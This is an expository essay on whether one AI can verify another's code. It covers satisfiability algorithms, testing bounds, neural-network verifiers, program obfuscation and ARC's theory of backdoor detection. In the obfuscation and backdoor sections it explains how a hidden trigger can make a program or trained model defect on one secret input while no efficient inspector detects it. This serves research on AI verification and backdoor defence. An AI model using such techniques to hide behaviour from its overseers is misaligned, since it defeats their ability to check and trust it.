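A problem can be NP-complete and still allow methods much faster than trying everything. The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) set a limit on how much faster, and the refutation of October 2026 removed it. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, report that algorithms from OpenAI and Anthropic solve 3SAT with n variables in time

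2^O(n log log n / √log n),

where the O hides a constant factor. They even count the solutions in that time.

*Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) explains one of OpenAI's two methods with a small example. Three switches have to satisfy two rules, "1 or 2 is on" and "2 or 3 is on". Five of the eight settings satisfy both. Because the rules share switch 2, counting the solutions to each rule separately and multiplying doesn't work. The method therefore replaces switch 2 in the second rule with a blend, (1 − T) times switch 2 plus T times switch 3. At T = 1 the second rule depends only on switch 3, so the rules no longer share a switch. The first rule then has three solutions and the second has one, giving 3 × 1 = 3. For other values of T, the count follows the line 5 − 2T. The method uses the value and slope at T = 1 to work back to T = 0, where the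 line gives the true count of 5. The full algorithm does this with far more complicated curves and has to balance the work of splitting the problem against the work of finding the slopes.

The improvement grows extremely slowly. If the hidden constant were 1, the exponent would be about 0.71n for a million variables and still about 0.36n for 10^100 variables. This is consistent with an older conjecture, the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed in 1990. It implies that no algorithm can reduce the exponent to a smaller power of n, such as n^0.99. Brunner and colleagues show that many results that relied on ETH survive under the older hypothesis with slightly weaker bounds, although a headline in *WIRED* declared decades of computer science research "irrelevant". For example, the older hypothesis still rules out scheduling n exams into three slots in 2^(n^0.99)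 steps.

Another problem for an inspector is that the new algorithms work on formulas rather than circuits. The standard conversion from a circuit to a formula adds a variable for the output of every gate. For an OR gate with inputs x and y and output z, it adds three clauses that force z to be true exactly when x or y is. The number of variables, n, is therefore roughly the number of gates plus the number of inputs.

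Suppose B is a circuit with 256 input bits and a million gates. Trying every input takes 2^256 runs of a million gates each, or about 2^276 steps. The formula has about 1,000,256 variables. Because the conversion adds only a few clauses per gate, the algorithm has a slightly better bound of 2^O(n / √log n), where n is the number of variables. Even if the hidden constant were 1, that would be about 2^269,000 steps. With that constant, the algorithm would beat trying every input only if the circuit had fewer than about 400 gates.

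The real constants are much larger. Dias and Lima calculate that with a hidden constant of 2, the general bound beats trying all 2^n settings only when n is above about 10^32, and with a constant of 3, only when n is above about 10^126. They also traced the constants through OpenAI's proof of the better bound. For formulas with a limited number of clauses per variable, the proof guarantees no improvement until the total count of variables and clauses is a number more than a billion binary digits long, and no formula that large could ever be written down. Better algorithms may follow, but A's developers can't use this one to check B.

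### Testing

A could instead run B on randomly chosen messages and look for a D. If B breaks the clause on a fraction p of messages, the chance that N random tests find no D is (1 − p)^N, or about e^(−pN) when p is small. This falls to 5% when N is about 3/p. So after 3,000 tests with no D, A can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in a thousand, and after three million, below one in a million. The calculation doesn't depend on how B works or how large it is.

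Whether random testing is enough depends on where the messages come from. If B will receive ordinary port traffic and A tests it on a random sample of the same traffic, a failure rate below one in a million may be enough for A. But a third party that wants A's figures can choose what it sends. Suppose B defects on just one of the 2^128 possible 128-bit messages. A third party that knows this message needs to send it only once, while A would need about 10^39 random tests to have a 95% chance of finding it. At a billion tests a second, that would take more than 10^22 years.

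Choosing the tests carefully doesn't solve this. In *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization*, Back de Luca and Fountoulakis (2026) asked how many input-output examples it takes to prove that a circuit computes exactly the intended function, knowing only the maximum number of gates it could have. The circuits they studied are made of threshold gates, which output 1 when a weighted sum of their inputs is large enough. For some functions a modest number of examples is enough. But if the circuit might have one gate more than the function needs, the number of examples becomes exponential in the number of input bits.

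The extra gate can detect one particular pattern in the input and force the wrong output when it appears. With t bits in the pattern, there are 2^t such faulty circuits, and each misbehaves on a different set of inputs. One example can rule out at most one of them, so a complete set needs at least 2^t examples. The same bound holds for a type of transformer with one extra attention head and six extra numbers at each position. Allowing the circuit a few mistakes barely reduces the number of examples needed. Allowing it to be wrong on a fixed fraction of inputs, say 1%, brings that number back down, but 1% of 2^128 inputs is still an enormous number of chances to defect.

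They also found errors of this kind that nobody had planted. They trained 150 small transformers to recognise correct sums of two 10-bit numbers, kept the ones that passed strict checks during training, and tested those on new sums. Ten made mistakes, typically on about five inputs each, and no two failed on the same input. Ten well-chosen tests would therefore expose all of them. With random tests, a 95% chance of exposing all ten would require 3,010,601 examples, about 96% of the test set. With 12-bit numbers, 44 of 150 transformers made mistakes.

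An inspector that reads the circuit might spot the extra gate immediately, unless someone has used obfuscation to hide it.

### Worst cases and ordinary cases

The difficulty of checking circuits in general is weak evidence that any particular circuit is hard to check. Chip designers regularly use SAT solvers, programs that search for a solution to a logical formula, on formulas with millions of variables, although the general problem is NP-complete. Those formulas come from highly structured designs, and the solvers exploit that structure. Likewise, the hardness results behind Agarwal's argument rule out a fast procedure that works for every network, but the developers of a particular network may have made it easy to check.

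Worst-case hardness doesn't automatically help an adversary either, because it implies only that hard-to-check circuits exist, and the adversary has to be able to produce one. One-way functions, if they exist, make this possible, because a program's author can use them to hide the message that triggers a defection. So A's developers should worry less about the complexity class of the general problem than about whether B's author wanted the code to be hard to check.

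For neural networks, practical tools lag well behind those for chips. Bergsträßer and colleagues note that verifiers for simple feed-forward networks have improved substantially over the past decade and are compared in an annual competition, while transformers "remain largely out of reach". Most of these tools check that small changes to an input don't change the network's answer, a property called robustness. A typical verifier starts with a range of values for each pixel of an image and calculates a range for every number the network computes, layer by layer. If the correct answer still scores highest in the worst case those ranges allow, the verifier certifies the image. If not, a small change may really alter the answer, or the ranges may just be too wide. Such a verifier is sound, because any image it certifies is robust, but incomplete, because it can fail to certify an image that is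 robust.

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, improved the step that handles attention. Given a range for each of K attention scores, the verifier needs the lowest possible value of a weighted average. This lowest value always occurs when each score is at either the top or the bottom of its range, which leaves 2^K combinations. They proved that after sorting the weights, the verifier needs to check only K + 1 of these. For 128 scores, it checks 129 combinations instead of about 10^38.

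They tested the method on small attention networks that classify handwritten digits, letting each pixel change by up to 0.03. For a network that only distinguishes 0 from 1, with the image cut into 49 patches, their verifier certified 92.5% of the correctly classified images, compared with 46.5% for a standard method. For a network that distinguishes all ten digits, using 16 patches, it certified 1.2%, compared with 0.1%. Methods that search for an exact answer can handle small cases but don't scale to ordinary softmax attention.

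A certificate for A's clause would have to cover every message B could receive, not just slight variations on one image. A slight variation is also harder to define for text than for images. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, a 2026 paper on a related method, varies the lists of numbers that represent words inside the network. It acknowledges that this limits what the results mean for language models, since a small change to those numbers need not correspond to any change in wording.

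The clause would also need an exact mathematical definition. Bollig points out that if people could define precisely which pictures show a dog, they probably wouldn't need a neural network to recognise one. "Contains A's figures, digit for digit" is easy to define, but "reveals A's figures" is much harder because B could paraphrase them.

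## Program obfuscation and what reading the code adds

B's developers may be willing to give A code it can run, but not want A to learn how it works. They could put the code through an obfuscator, a compiler that makes a program's code unintelligible without changing its behaviour. Commercial obfuscators rename variables, shuffle instructions and add junk code, but a patient reader can often reverse these changes. Cryptographers wanted a guarantee against this, and their attempts to define one also bear on the more general question of how much an inspector can learn from reading a program's code that it couldn't learn by running the program.

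### The virtual black box

The strongest guarantee would make reading the code worthless. Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2001), in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, defined a virtual-black-box (VBB) obfuscator as an algorithm O that turns any circuit F into a circuit O(F) and meets three conditions:

1. O(F) gives the same output as F on every input.
2. O(F) is at most polynomially larger than F.
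3. Whatever an efficient algorithm can work out from O(F), an efficient algorithm with only black-box access to F can work out too.

Black-box access means being able to run F on chosen inputs without seeing its code. Formally, for every efficient reader R there must be an efficient tester T such that, for every circuit F,

|Pr[R(O(F)) = 1] − Pr[T^F(|F|) = 1]| ≤ ε(|F|).

R gets the obfuscated code, while T gets only the size of F and the ability to run it. The error ε must be negligible, meaning it shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² and every other inverse polynomial.

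R and T output only a single bit because the definition would be impossible to meet for some programs if they could output more. R could output O(F), which is a working copy of F, and T can't produce a working copy when F is hard to learn from examples.

With a VBB obfuscator, B's developers could reduce A to testing, and testing will practically never find one bad message among 2^128.

### A secret that no obfuscator can hide

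Barak and colleagues proved that no efficient VBB obfuscator exists. Their proof uses a program like this one:

```
def vault(mode, x):
    if mode == 0:
        return secret if x == password else 0
    if mode == 1:
        return 1 if run(x, password) == secret else 0
```

The password and the secret are random 128-bit numbers that appear in the code. In mode 1, the program treats x as another program and runs it on the password for a limited number of steps. An empty vault, used for comparison, is the same except that mode 0 always returns 0.

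Someone who can only run the two programs can't tell them apart. In mode 0, they differ only on the password, and each guess has a 1 in 2^128 chance of being right. In mode 1, both return 0 unless the tester submits a program that turns the password into the secret, and the tester has no such program.

Someone who holds the code does have such a program, because the vault is one. The reader writes a short program g that calls the vault in mode 0, then submits g to the vault in mode 1. A real vault returns 1, while an empty vault returns 0 except in the very unlikely case that the secret is itself 0. This works however scrambled the code is, because it relies only on what the code does. So R can distinguish the two programs after obfuscation and T cannot, which contradicts the third condition.

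Circuits need an extra step. A circuit accepts inputs of a fixed length, and its own description is longer than that, so g doesn't fit into the vault. Barak and colleagues got round this by replacing mode 1 with three services that let the reader run g one gate at a time on encrypted data:

- The circuit hands out the bits of the password, encrypted under a key inside the circuit.
- Given two encrypted bits and a type of gate, it returns the gate's output, also encrypted.
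- Given encryptions of the bits of the secret, it returns the password.

A reader starts with the encrypted password and uses the second service to work through the gates of mode 0. This produces an encrypted copy of the secret, which the reader exchanges for the password. A tester can't do this because it can't see the gates.

Suitable encryption exists if one-way functions exist. An efficient VBB obfuscator would itself provide a one-way function, because obfuscating a program that reveals a random bit only when given a random password would be easy to do but infeasible to reverse. The impossibility result therefore doesn't depend on any unproved assumption.

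Adding one more mode lets anyone holding any version of the program recover the password and rebuild the original source code exactly. Given the correct password, this mode returns the circuit for the three services and a random string, the tag, which looks like noise to a tester. This result holds if one-way functions exist, even for an obfuscator with unlimited running time. A modified construction defeats obfuscators that sometimes change the program's output, as long as an error on any given input is very unlikely.

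Reading the code can reveal more than testing here because code is a compact description of a program's behaviour that other programs can take as input. A list of test results can replace the code only if the behaviour is simple enough to learn from those results. However, the vault is a contrived program, and the proof does not guarantee that A would gain anything by reading B.

### A scaled-down Rice's theorem

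Rice's theorem doesn't carry over directly to circuits, because an inspector can decide some behavioural properties, such as how a circuit replies to the all-zeros message, by running the circuit once without reading its code. Barak and colleagues therefore conjectured that if an efficient randomized algorithm can decide a behavioural property from a circuit's code, another can decide it with only black-box access to the circuit and a bound on its size.

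A virtual black-box (VBB) obfuscator would have proved that reading a program's code reveals nothing about its behavior that a tester couldn't learn by running it. An inspector that judges every circuit correctly gives the same verdict on a circuit F and its obfuscated version O(F), because both compute the same function. A tester who could only run F could have worked out anything the inspector learned from reading O(F).

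Impagliazzo, Kabanets and colleagues (2017), in *Does Looking Inside a Circuit Help?*, call the conjecture the Black-Box Hypothesis. A tester looking for a single D among 2^n messages needs on the order of 2^n runs, so under the hypothesis no efficient algorithm could decide from the code whether a circuit ever outputs D. That problem is NP-complete, so a proof of the hypothesis would also prove that P differs from NP.

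The hypothesis applies only to inspectors that get every circuit right, so even if it is true, reading the code could still help an inspector that is sound but incomplete. Suppose the last gate of B's circuit outputs C whatever it receives. By reading that gate, the inspector can establish that B never outputs D, which no feasible number of tests could do.

Barak and colleagues also considered a version in which the inspector has to be right only about circuits in a given set. This version is false if one-way functions exist. In one counterexample, the set is all circuits that behave like some vault with a tag, and the property is that the tag starts with a 1. An inspector can recover the tag from any version of the code, but a tester can do no better than guess.

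This counterexample does not refute the main hypothesis, because the hypothesis also requires correct answers about circuits outside the set. The inspector would have to check that the circuit it received and the vault it rebuilt give the same output on every input. Deciding whether two circuits agree on every input is coNP-complete in general, and nobody knows a fast way to do it in this case.

The main hypothesis has been neither proved nor disproved, and Chapman and Williams (2021) call it "still a major open problem" in *Black-Box Hypotheses and Lower Bounds*. Impagliazzo and colleagues offer evidence that disproving it would be hard too, because some kinds of counterexample would give fast algorithms for deciding whether a circuit ever outputs D.

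Their method is easiest to see for the property "an even number of messages get the reply D". Suppose an inspector could decide this quickly from the code, and we want to know whether a circuit F ever outputs D. A randomized technique that Leslie Valiant and Vijay Vazirani published in 1986 turns F into a new circuit. The new circuit never outputs D if F never does, and has a reasonable chance of outputting D on exactly one message if F does. Zero is even and one is odd, so we can tell whether F ever outputs D by repeating the randomized step several times and having the inspector check each new circuit.

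For other properties, Impagliazzo and colleagues start from a circuit whose status is sensitive, meaning that changing its reply to any one of a great many messages would change whether it has the property. They change its replies wherever the new circuit outputs D, shift the location of the change at random, and look for a change in the verdict. If the number of sensitive messages is exponential in n, the message length, this leads to circuits of size 2^o(n) that decide whether an n-input circuit of size up to 2^o(n) ever outputs D. (The notation o(n) means something that grows more slowly than n.)

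In 2017 such a result would have contradicted a version of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. New algorithms have since disproved that version, which weakens the evidence a little, but they don't come close to handling circuits this large.

Chapman and Williams proved the hypothesis for much weaker inspectors. Their main example is AC0, the class of circuits with a fixed number of layers whose AND and OR gates can take any number of inputs. AC0 circuits of polynomial size can't compute parity, which is whether a string contains an even number of 1s. Suppose such an inspector could decide some non-trivial behavioural property that circuit F₁ has and F₂ lacks. For any string y, build a circuit that contains y, computes its parity, and then acts like F₁ if the parity is even and like F₂ if it is odd. The inspector's verdict would reveal the parity of y, which the inspector can't compute. These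 inspectors, which are too weak even to run the circuits they read, therefore can't decide any non-trivial behavioural property of general circuits, including the reply to the all-zeros message.

### Indistinguishability obfuscation

Since VBB obfuscation is impossible, Barak and colleagues proposed a weaker goal. An indistinguishability obfuscator, or iO, also keeps the circuit's behaviour and makes it at most polynomially larger. Instead of the black-box condition, it has to satisfy

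|Pr[R(O(F₁)) = 1] − Pr[R(O(F₂)) = 1]| ≤ ε(k)

for every efficient reader R and any two circuits F₁ and F₂ that have the same size k and the same behaviour. For example, one circuit might add a list of numbers from left to right and another might add them in pairs. After obfuscation, nobody could feasibly tell which circuit the code came from.

One slow obfuscator of this kind takes a circuit F and outputs the first circuit in dictionary order that has the same size and behaviour. It outputs the same circuit for F₁ and F₂, but finding that circuit could take exponential time, so the challenge was to find an efficient obfuscator.

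The definition doesn't guarantee that any particular secret stays hidden. If every version of a program reveals its secret, as every version of the vault does, iO can't protect it. But Barak and colleagues proved that an efficient iO hides whatever any other obfuscator can hide. Suppose Q is another obfuscator, and we pad F with idle gates until it is as large as Q(F). The padded F then has the same size and behaviour as Q(F), so nobody can feasibly tell O(padded F) from O(Q(F)). Anyone who holds Q(F) could compute O(Q(F)), so O(Q(F)) can't reveal anything that Q(F) conceals, and neither can O(padded F). This is why Bitansky, Canetti and colleagues (2014), in *The Impossibility of Obfuscation with Auxiliary Input or a Universal Simulator*, describe iO as "best possible" obfuscation.

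Bitansky and colleagues also used iO to show that the vault is less unusual than it looks. They considered pseudorandom functions, which are standard building blocks of encryption. Each uses a secret key, and its outputs look random to anyone without the key. Suppose the reader also has a helper program that accepts a circuit of limited size, runs it on a fixed list of inputs and returns a scrambled form of the results. Anyone with code for the pseudorandom function, in any form, can feed that code to the helper. Someone who can only run the function has no suitable circuit to feed it, because the random-looking outputs can't be compressed into one that is small enough. So if iO exists, no obfuscator can make the code of any pseudorandom function as uninformative as black-box access for a reader with such a helper. The argument needs iO to protect the helper's own key.

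### An inspector that must accept both or neither

For A's clause, by contrast, iO can make reading the code useless. The argument uses a pseudorandom generator, a function G that efficiently stretches a short random string, the seed, into a longer string that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from a truly random one. Such generators exist exactly when one-way functions do. Let G turn 128 bits into 256.

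Suppose B's developers have a program, `honest_reply`, that keeps the clause on every 128-bit message. Someone adds a test in front of it:

```
def reply(message):
    if G(message) == y:
        return "D"
    return honest_reply(message)
```

What this program does depends on where the 256-bit string y came from. If y is random, the test is almost certainly harmless, because G has at most 2^128 possible outputs among 2^256 strings, so the chance that any message produces y is at most one in 2^128. If someone picked a random seed s and set y = G(s), the program replies D to the message s. If G never gives two seeds the same output, s is the only message that triggers a defection, and finding s from y is infeasible.

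Now put three programs of equal size through iO:

| Program before obfuscation | Does it ever output D? |
|---|---|
| Honest: `honest_reply`, with idle gates as padding | No |
| Harmless: `reply` with a random y | Almost certainly not |
| Sabotaged: `reply` with y = G(s) | Yes, on s |

No efficient inspector can tell the honest program from the harmless one, because they have the same size and behaviour. It can't tell the harmless one from the sabotaged one either. If it could, anyone could test whether a string y came from the generator by building `reply` around y, obfuscating the program and running the inspector on it. So no efficient inspector can tell the honest program from the sabotaged one. If it accepts the honest program with probability 0.9, it accepts the sabotaged one with a probability extremely close to 0.9. An efficient inspector that is sound has to reject the sabotaged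 program nearly every time, so it also rejects the honest one nearly every time.

Even without obfuscation, an inspector can't tell a random y from G(s). But it can see the test and safely reject every program that contains one like it, since honest developers don't need one. Obfuscation removes this option by hiding the test. The argument works for every honest program, so a sound and efficient inspector has to reject practically all code padded and obfuscated in this way, whoever wrote it.

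Random tests won't expose the sabotage, and whoever chose s can give it to the third party that wants A's figures. A can still protect itself by refusing obfuscated code or by asking for a proof along with it, but this burdens honest developers who want to keep their methods secret. The argument also assumes an inspector with limited computing time, since one that could run the program 2^128 times could try every message. And because the argument concerns circuits in general, it doesn't settle how well anyone could hide such a trigger in a trained neural network.

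### Whether iO exists

In 2001 Barak and colleagues saw only "very slight" hope of achieving iO. Sanjam Garg and colleagues proposed the first candidate for all circuits in 2013. In 2021 Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai published the first construction based on well-studied assumptions. Jain, Lin and Sahai assume that certain problems about noisy linear equations are hard, that secure pseudorandom generators exist whose output bits each depend on only a few bits of the seed, and that certain bilinear maps are secure. Bilinear maps, a tool from elliptic-curve cryptography, allow a limited kind of multiplication on hidden numbers.

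Goldberg, Juvekar and Kabanets (2026), in *Non-Levin NP-Hardness of Implicit MCSP and PAC Learning under Few Assumptions*, report a "strong consensus" among cryptographers that iO probably exists, though nobody has proved it outright. Barhoush, Morimae and Movassagh (2026), in *Separating Quantum Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Falsifiable Assumptions*, point out that the assumption about bilinear maps fails against quantum computers. No construction from well-founded assumptions resists quantum attacks.

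Researchers have tried to fill this gap with lattice problems, which no known quantum algorithm solves efficiently. The standard one is learning with errors (LWE), where an attacker must recover hidden numbers from equations that are slightly wrong. Plain LWE hasn't been enough for iO, so researchers have added assumptions that it stays hard when the attacker also gets certain hints. Barhoush and colleagues describe these assumptions as ad hoc and note that several have been broken. Work continues, and *Registered Attribute-Based Encryption with Publicly Verifiable Certified Deletion, Everlasting Security, and More* (Murshid, Sarkar and Mandal, 2026) builds an encryption scheme on a recent lattice-based iO construction that relies on a variant called equivocal LWE.

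The argument against inspectors needs less than full iO in its simplest case, where the honest program replies C to everything. It needs only null-iO, which makes circuits that never output D indistinguishable from one another. Cryptographers can build null-iO from another variant, evasive LWE, that may resist quantum attacks, though Murshid and colleagues note that assumptions of this type are "under scrutiny".

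One-way functions are probably not enough to build iO. Mohammad Mahmoody and colleagues showed, under standard conjectures, that no construction can get iO from one-way functions or collision-resistant hash functions if it uses them only as black boxes. The argument against inspectors therefore needs iO as a separate assumption. There is also no black-box construction of collision-resistant hash functions from iO and one-way functions, which *Cryptography meets worst-case complexity* (Ilango and Lombardi, 2025) cites as a limit on iO's power.

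Assuming a conjecture about quantum proofs, Barhoush and colleagues show that a restricted but natural type of security proof can't base iO for quantum circuits on any falsifiable assumption, at least if the obfuscated program is ordinary data. A falsifiable assumption is one that an efficient referee can test by playing a game against an attacker, and nearly all standard assumptions in cryptography are falsifiable. This barrier to proving security doesn't apply to ordinary circuits like B. For iO that protects ordinary circuits against quantum attackers, there is neither a construction from standard assumptions nor a similar barrier.

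A more immediate obstacle is that the known constructions from well-studied assumptions are far too slow for ordinary software. "Efficient" in the definition means only polynomial, so an obfuscator would qualify even if it raised the number of gates to the fourth power and turned a million gates into 10^24. Ilango and Lombardi describe iO's main role as one in "existential" theoretical cryptography. A is much more likely to receive code from a commercial obfuscator, which doesn't offer iO's guarantee. The argument still shows that nobody should expect to find an efficient inspector that is sound and accepts all honest code.

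### What the new satisfiability algorithms change

Many results about iO assume subexponential security, meaning that an attack needs more than about 2^(n^c) steps to succeed, where n measures the length of the keys and c is some constant between 0 and 1. Any such c is enough, because developers can compensate for a small c by using longer keys. For example, if c is 0.5 and n is 16,384, an attack needs about 2^128 steps.

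The algorithms that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis could be used to attack these schemes, because breaking them is an NP search problem. To find the trigger in B's code, for instance, an attacker could write G(message) = y as a logical formula and solve it. But these algorithms are slow enough to be consistent with subexponential security. The exponent in their running time, n log log n / √log n up to a constant factor, eventually exceeds n^c for every c below 1. For a million variables, it is about 0.71n if the hidden constant is 1, while n^0.9 is only about 0.25n and n^0.5 is 0.001n.

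For a typical generator, the attack is worse than guessing the seed, because the formula has a variable for every gate. For large enough n, the algorithms improve on guessing when each output bit depends on only a few bits of the seed, as in the generators behind the 2021 construction. In *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time*, Strassle and Subercaseaux (2026) derive a time bound of 2^O(n/√log n) for solving sets of constraints on n variables, where each constraint is a circuit. The bound applies when each constraint involves at most n^0.9 variables and the average variable appears in a fixed number of constraints. An attacker could treat 2n output bits of such a generator as constraints of this kind. These generators therefore can't have fully exponential security, such as 2^(0.01n). The bound doesn't rule out security of 2^(n^c) for a fixed c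 below 1, because n/√log n exceeds n^c once n is large enough.

Anthropic's algorithm, like OpenAI's, is an improvement only in theory. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that for general 3SAT, algorithms of this type offer no improvement until the formula has about 2^6000 variables.

Cryptographers have known of an attack like this for more than 20 years. It applies to learning parity with noise (LPN), in which the attacker gets many equations about hidden bits, each correct with a probability slightly above one half, and must distinguish them from random ones. Kothari, Lin and Manohar (2026), in *Strongly Refuting Semirandom Linear Systems in Subexponential Time*, describe the best known attack, which dates from 2003. It groups equations whose last block of coefficients matches, adds equations within each group to cancel that block,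 and repeats this until only one unknown is left. Each addition produces a less reliable equation, so the attack needs an enormous number of them. It takes 2^O(n/log n) steps, which is faster than the new bounds for satisfiability. Researchers still rely on the assumption that LPN is hard, and at least one later iO construction uses a sparse form of it.

A much faster satisfiability algorithm would threaten iO schemes. Brunner and colleagues use a measure called the power index, the smallest exponent a for which an algorithm can solve inputs of length L in roughly 2^(L^a) steps. Even with the new algorithms, the power index of satisfiability could still be 1. If it were 0.5, some schemes would need much longer keys, but subexponential security would still be possible. If it were 0, no scheme of this kind could have subexponential security. A positive power index wouldn't prove that iO is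 secure, because it would show only that some formulas are hard to solve, and an attacker needs to solve only the ones that the scheme produces.

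## Finding behaviour hidden in circuits and trained networks

The obfuscated programs in the last argument were circuits, but the AIs in a real agreement would probably be trained neural networks. Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under cryptographic assumptions and for some kinds of model, whoever trains the model can plant behaviour that no efficient inspector can detect. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) showed in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs from outside face similar barriers.

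In the 2022 result, the inspector has to judge the model as a whole. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies the easier task of judging each input as it arrives. The paper came from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a group that studies the theory of AI safety. It defines a backdoor as a change that makes a program misbehave on a rare input, the trigger, and almost nowhere else.

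Suppose B answers requests for data with yes or no, using a model that B's owner bought from an outside supplier. Both answers are often correct, so a wrong "yes" doesn't stand out. If every D could be recognised from the output alone, a filter on the output would be enough. The owner wants to check, for each request, whether the supplier has tampered with the answer. A could run the same check if the deal let A see B's incoming requests.

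### The game

Christiano and colleagues model this as a game with four steps:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from some class, such as all decision trees up to a certain size.
2. Chance draws the trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses an altered function f* from the same class. It must differ from f on x*, but on no more than a fraction ε of inputs overall.
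4. A coin flip decides whether the defender gets f with a fresh random input or f* with x*. The defender sees the complete code and has to say which pair it is.

Guessing wins half the time. A class is defendable if some strategy wins with probability close to 1, even against an attacker who knows the strategy.

The attacker must commit to f before the trigger x* is drawn at random, because otherwise it could cheat by removing a backdoor instead of adding one. Consider the functions that answer yes to exactly one request. If the attacker saw x* first, it could choose an f that says yes only to x*, and an f* that says yes only to some other random request. These functions differ on just two inputs. In both cases the defender gets a function with a single "yes" in a random place, together with an unrelated random request, so it can only guess.

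### A defender with unlimited computing power

How well a defender can do depends on how flexible the class of functions is, which is usually measured by its Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. This is the size of the largest set of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. Take rules of the form "yes if the shipment weighs more than θ tonnes". For a single shipment, either answer is possible. For two shipments, no θ gives yes for the lighter and no for the heavier, so the VC dimension is 1. Rules that answer yes only between a lower and an upper limit have VC dimension 2.

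For a class with VC dimension d, Christiano and colleagues proved that a defender with unlimited computing power can win with probability at least 1 − 15dε, and that no strategy can guarantee more than 1 − ½(d − 1)ε, as long as that is above one half. If d is 1,000 and the attacker may change one answer in a million, the best guarantee lies between 98.5% and 99.95%. If the attacker may change one in a thousand, the best guarantee is at most about 50.05%, barely better than guessing.

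The defender wins by relearning the function. It runs the program it received on a random sample of inputs, uses only those answers to predict the answer to the request, and compares the prediction with the program's actual output. It repeats this with many fresh samples and takes a majority vote. With ε at one in a million, each sample has 200,000 inputs and at most a one in five chance of including any input where the attacker changed the answer, so most of the predictions come from unaltered data and match the original answer.

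The sample has to be large enough to learn from, which depends on d, and small enough to miss the changes, which depends on ε. When ε is close to 1/d, no sample size meets both conditions. The attacker can then take d inputs on which every pattern of answers is possible, start from a random pattern and flip one answer. The result is also a random pattern, so nothing about it looks wrong.

### A defender with limited time

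The prediction method behind this theorem takes exponential time, but for many classes a faster one works. The standard definition of efficient learning is PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning. It requires a polynomial-time algorithm that takes random examples of any function in the class and very probably finds a rule that is right on nearly all inputs. Christiano and colleagues replace the slow method with such an algorithm, which gives an efficient defence if ε is small enough. So every class that can be learned efficiently can also be defended efficiently.

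The converse fails, because some classes of functions are easy to defend but can't be learned efficiently. One example is a set of 2^n functions that each answer every n-bit input by an independent coin flip. Nobody can learn one efficiently from examples, yet defending them is trivial, because any two disagree on about half of all inputs and so the attacker has no suitable f* to switch to. If each function may also have one special-cased input, the attacker does have a suitable f*, but the defender can read the code and check whether a given input is the special case. These functions need an enormous shared table of coin flips, but Christiano and colleagues conjecture that an efficient example also exists if one-way functions do.

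If one-way functions and iO exist, no polynomial-time defender can do noticeably better than guessing against general circuits of polynomial size, even when the attacker changes the answer to only one input out of 2^n. The proof uses pseudorandom functions, so the defender can't work out the original answer without the secret key, and iO hides any sign of the change. This defender fails even when given the trigger, whereas the inspector in the last section failed because it couldn't find the trigger among 2^128 messages.

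The defender's only obstacle is computing time. A class's VC dimension can't exceed the number of bits needed to write down one of its programs, so a defender with unlimited computing power would almost always beat this attacker. Shallow circuits, whose depth grows only with the logarithm of n, lie between the two cases. They are probably infeasible to learn, and it is an open question whether they have an efficient defence.

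### An example with decision trees

A decision tree checks one bit of the input at a time. The value of each bit determines which bit the tree checks next, until it reaches a leaf, which holds the output. Suppose requests are strings of 40 random bits and B's model is a tree with at most 32 leaves. The original tree grants a request if the request's first two bits are both 1, which takes three leaves.

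Suppose the trigger is a request that starts with 0. Where the original tree refuses at once, the altered tree checks 29 more bits and grants the request only if all of them match the trigger. The altered tree has exactly 32 leaves and changes the answer for about one request in a billion.

The defender rejects any request for which the tree checks 12 or more different bits. The tree checks 30 for the trigger, so the defender catches it. False alarms are rare for every tree of this size, because a random request reaches a given leaf at depth 12 or more with probability at most 1/4096, and the total for 32 such leaves is less than 1%.

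The attacker can't avoid detection by putting the trigger on a shorter branch. If both trees asked at most 11 questions about the trigger, the two branches together would fix at most 22 bits. Every request that shares those bits would get the same pair of conflicting answers, so the trees would disagree on at least one request in 2^22, or about four million. An attacker who may change fewer answers than that needs a long branch in one of the trees. The original tree was fixed before the trigger was drawn at random, so the trigger has less than a 1% chance of landing on a long branch there. Otherwise the long branch is in the altered tree, where the defender will see it.

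This defence runs the tree once and needs no sample of other requests, so it is much faster than learning the tree. Christiano and colleagues call it mechanistic because it looks at how the program arrived at its answer. But the calculation relies on the bits of ordinary requests being independent coin flips, which isn't true of real requests. The idea is also hard to apply to other programs. For a formula made of AND and OR gates, the defender might look for a gate receiving an unusual combination of inputs. But Thomas Read found two formulas that differ on a single input, and in the altered one every gate receives each combination at least one time in eight on random inputs, so no combination is unusual. The defender would first have to rewrite the formula in a simpler form that reveals the rare case.

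### The no-coincidence conjecture

Counting questions works because a short calculation explains why an honest tree rarely uses many. ARC hopes that surprising facts about other programs have explanations too. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has described a similar expectation. If the digit 3 made up 11% of the digits of π instead of 10%, mathematicians would expect to find a reason, even if nobody had a proof.

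In 2025, Eric Neyman turned this into a precise conjecture about circuits, in the Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle*. It concerns circuits with 3n input and 3n output bits that are reversible, meaning that different inputs always give different outputs. The surprising property, P, is that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros.

For n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit shuffled all 30-bit strings at random, each of those inputs would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros, so we would expect about a thousand such outputs. The chance of getting none is roughly e^(−1024), or 10^(−445), and for general n it is roughly e^(−2^n). Some circuits do produce none, for an obvious reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns ten final zeros into ten final ones.

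According to the conjecture, there is a polynomial-time verifier V that reads a circuit together with a piece of advice, and

- for every circuit with property P, some advice of polynomial length makes V accept;
- for 99% of random reversible circuits, no advice makes V accept.

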